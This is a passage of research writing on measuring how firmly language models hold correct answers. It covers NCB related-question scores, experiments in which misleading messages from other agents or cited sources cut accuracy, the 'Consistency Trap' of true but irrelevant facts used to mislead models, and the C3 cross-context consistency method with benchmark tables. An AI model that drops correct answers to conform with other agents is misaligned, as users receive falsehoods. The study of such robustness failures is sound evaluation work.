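Asking a model the same question repeatedly is not enough to tell whether it will keep its answer. In a pilot experiment, researchers selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they then showed it a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

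The main experiments used milder interference, again on questions that each model had answered correctly every time. Some contexts contained messages from other agents, and others cited sources such as blogs or academic papers. The table compares accuracy (%) on the 35% of questions with the lowest NCB and the 35% with the highest.

| Model | Other agents, low NCB | Other agents, high NCB | Cited sources, low NCB | Cited sources, high NCB |
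|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

Without the misleading context, accuracy in every group was above 99%. With it, accuracy was generally 8 to 12 points higher on answers where the model also knew the related facts. In one case, when OLMo-2 reasoned step by step after reading misleading sources, the gap was only 1.1 points (78.1% against 77.0%).

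So related questions provide information that repeating one question does not. But every target answer in these comparisons was correct, so the experiments measure how robust true answers are and don't show that false answers score lower. NCB also needs verified answers to the related questions. For this dataset, a second model, a web search and three human experts were used to check them. Someone with the resources to do that could usually check the original statement directly.

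Removing that requirement would change what the score measures. The researchers wrote the related questions about the *correct* answer, but a detector has only the model's answer, which may be wrong. If the model names Leibniz when the answer is Newton, it may still answer every question about Leibniz's life correctly. *Illusions of Confidence* calls such a set of true but irrelevant facts a "Consistency Trap" and uses it to mislead models. A detector that wrote its questions about Leibniz could be misled in the same way. It would need a question that connects Leibniz to the original claim, and a model with a firm misconception might get that question wrong too.

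### Consistency across contexts

One way to look for weakly held answers without verified facts is to change the context of the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, justify this with a definition of entailment. It uses the same weighted possible situations as the earlier rules for scores, but here these "worlds" stand for the model's own mixture of views. A prompt *f* fully entails an answer *g* if no world makes *f* true and *g* false. Otherwise, the degree of entailment is

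P(f entails g) = 1 − total probability of the worlds where f is true and g is false

Whether one statement entails another in this sense depends on the language model's background beliefs, unlike the output of an NLI model. For example, "Paris is in a European country" entails "France is a European country" only for a model whose background beliefs include that Paris is in France.

The definition can also give a high value when the answer has little support. If *f* has a probability of 0.2, and *g* is false in half of the worlds where *f* is true, the degree of entailment is still 0.9, although *g* has only a 50% chance of being true given *f*. However, Wu and colleagues treat each change of context as a sample from a different world and measure how much the answers change, without ever calculating the degree of entailment.

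Their method, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the researchers add a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The C3 score is 1 minus the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the answers with and without such sentences. For each question, the researchers drew 30 answers with them and 30 without. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 16 models, for the four benchmarks that mainly test knowledge.

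| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Same question repeated | Question paraphrased | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 49.0 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 82.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 49.6 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 87.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 72.2 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 49.6 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 59.7 |

C3 beat repetition on all four, by 1.5 to 7.9 points, but some of the gain may come from drawing two sets of answers instead of one. On FActScore, C3 had a lower AUC-PR for detecting errors than repetition did (70.1 against 73.1). Stated confidence did about as well as guessing, far below its average of 72 on free answers in Wang and Zhang's benchmark. Wu and colleagues did not test P(True). The results therefore don't show that C3 is better than a good direct score.

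C3 tests the same fact each time, so it is closer to sampling consistency than to a premise check. It can catch an answer that a model repeats under one prompt but changes under another. A simpler experiment gives an idea of how many false answers stay the same when the prompt changes. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) made an old GPT-3 model begin its answer with phrases such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the dataset, 83% to 90% of the true answers stayed the same, but so did 33% to 48% of the false ones.

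Wu and colleagues found the same limit. For each question, they averaged accuracy and C3 over the 16 models. They labelled questions "biased" if accuracy was low but answers were stable, because the models kept giving wrong answers whatever the context. The statistics benchmark, where C3 had its lowest AUROC, contains a large cluster of these questions.
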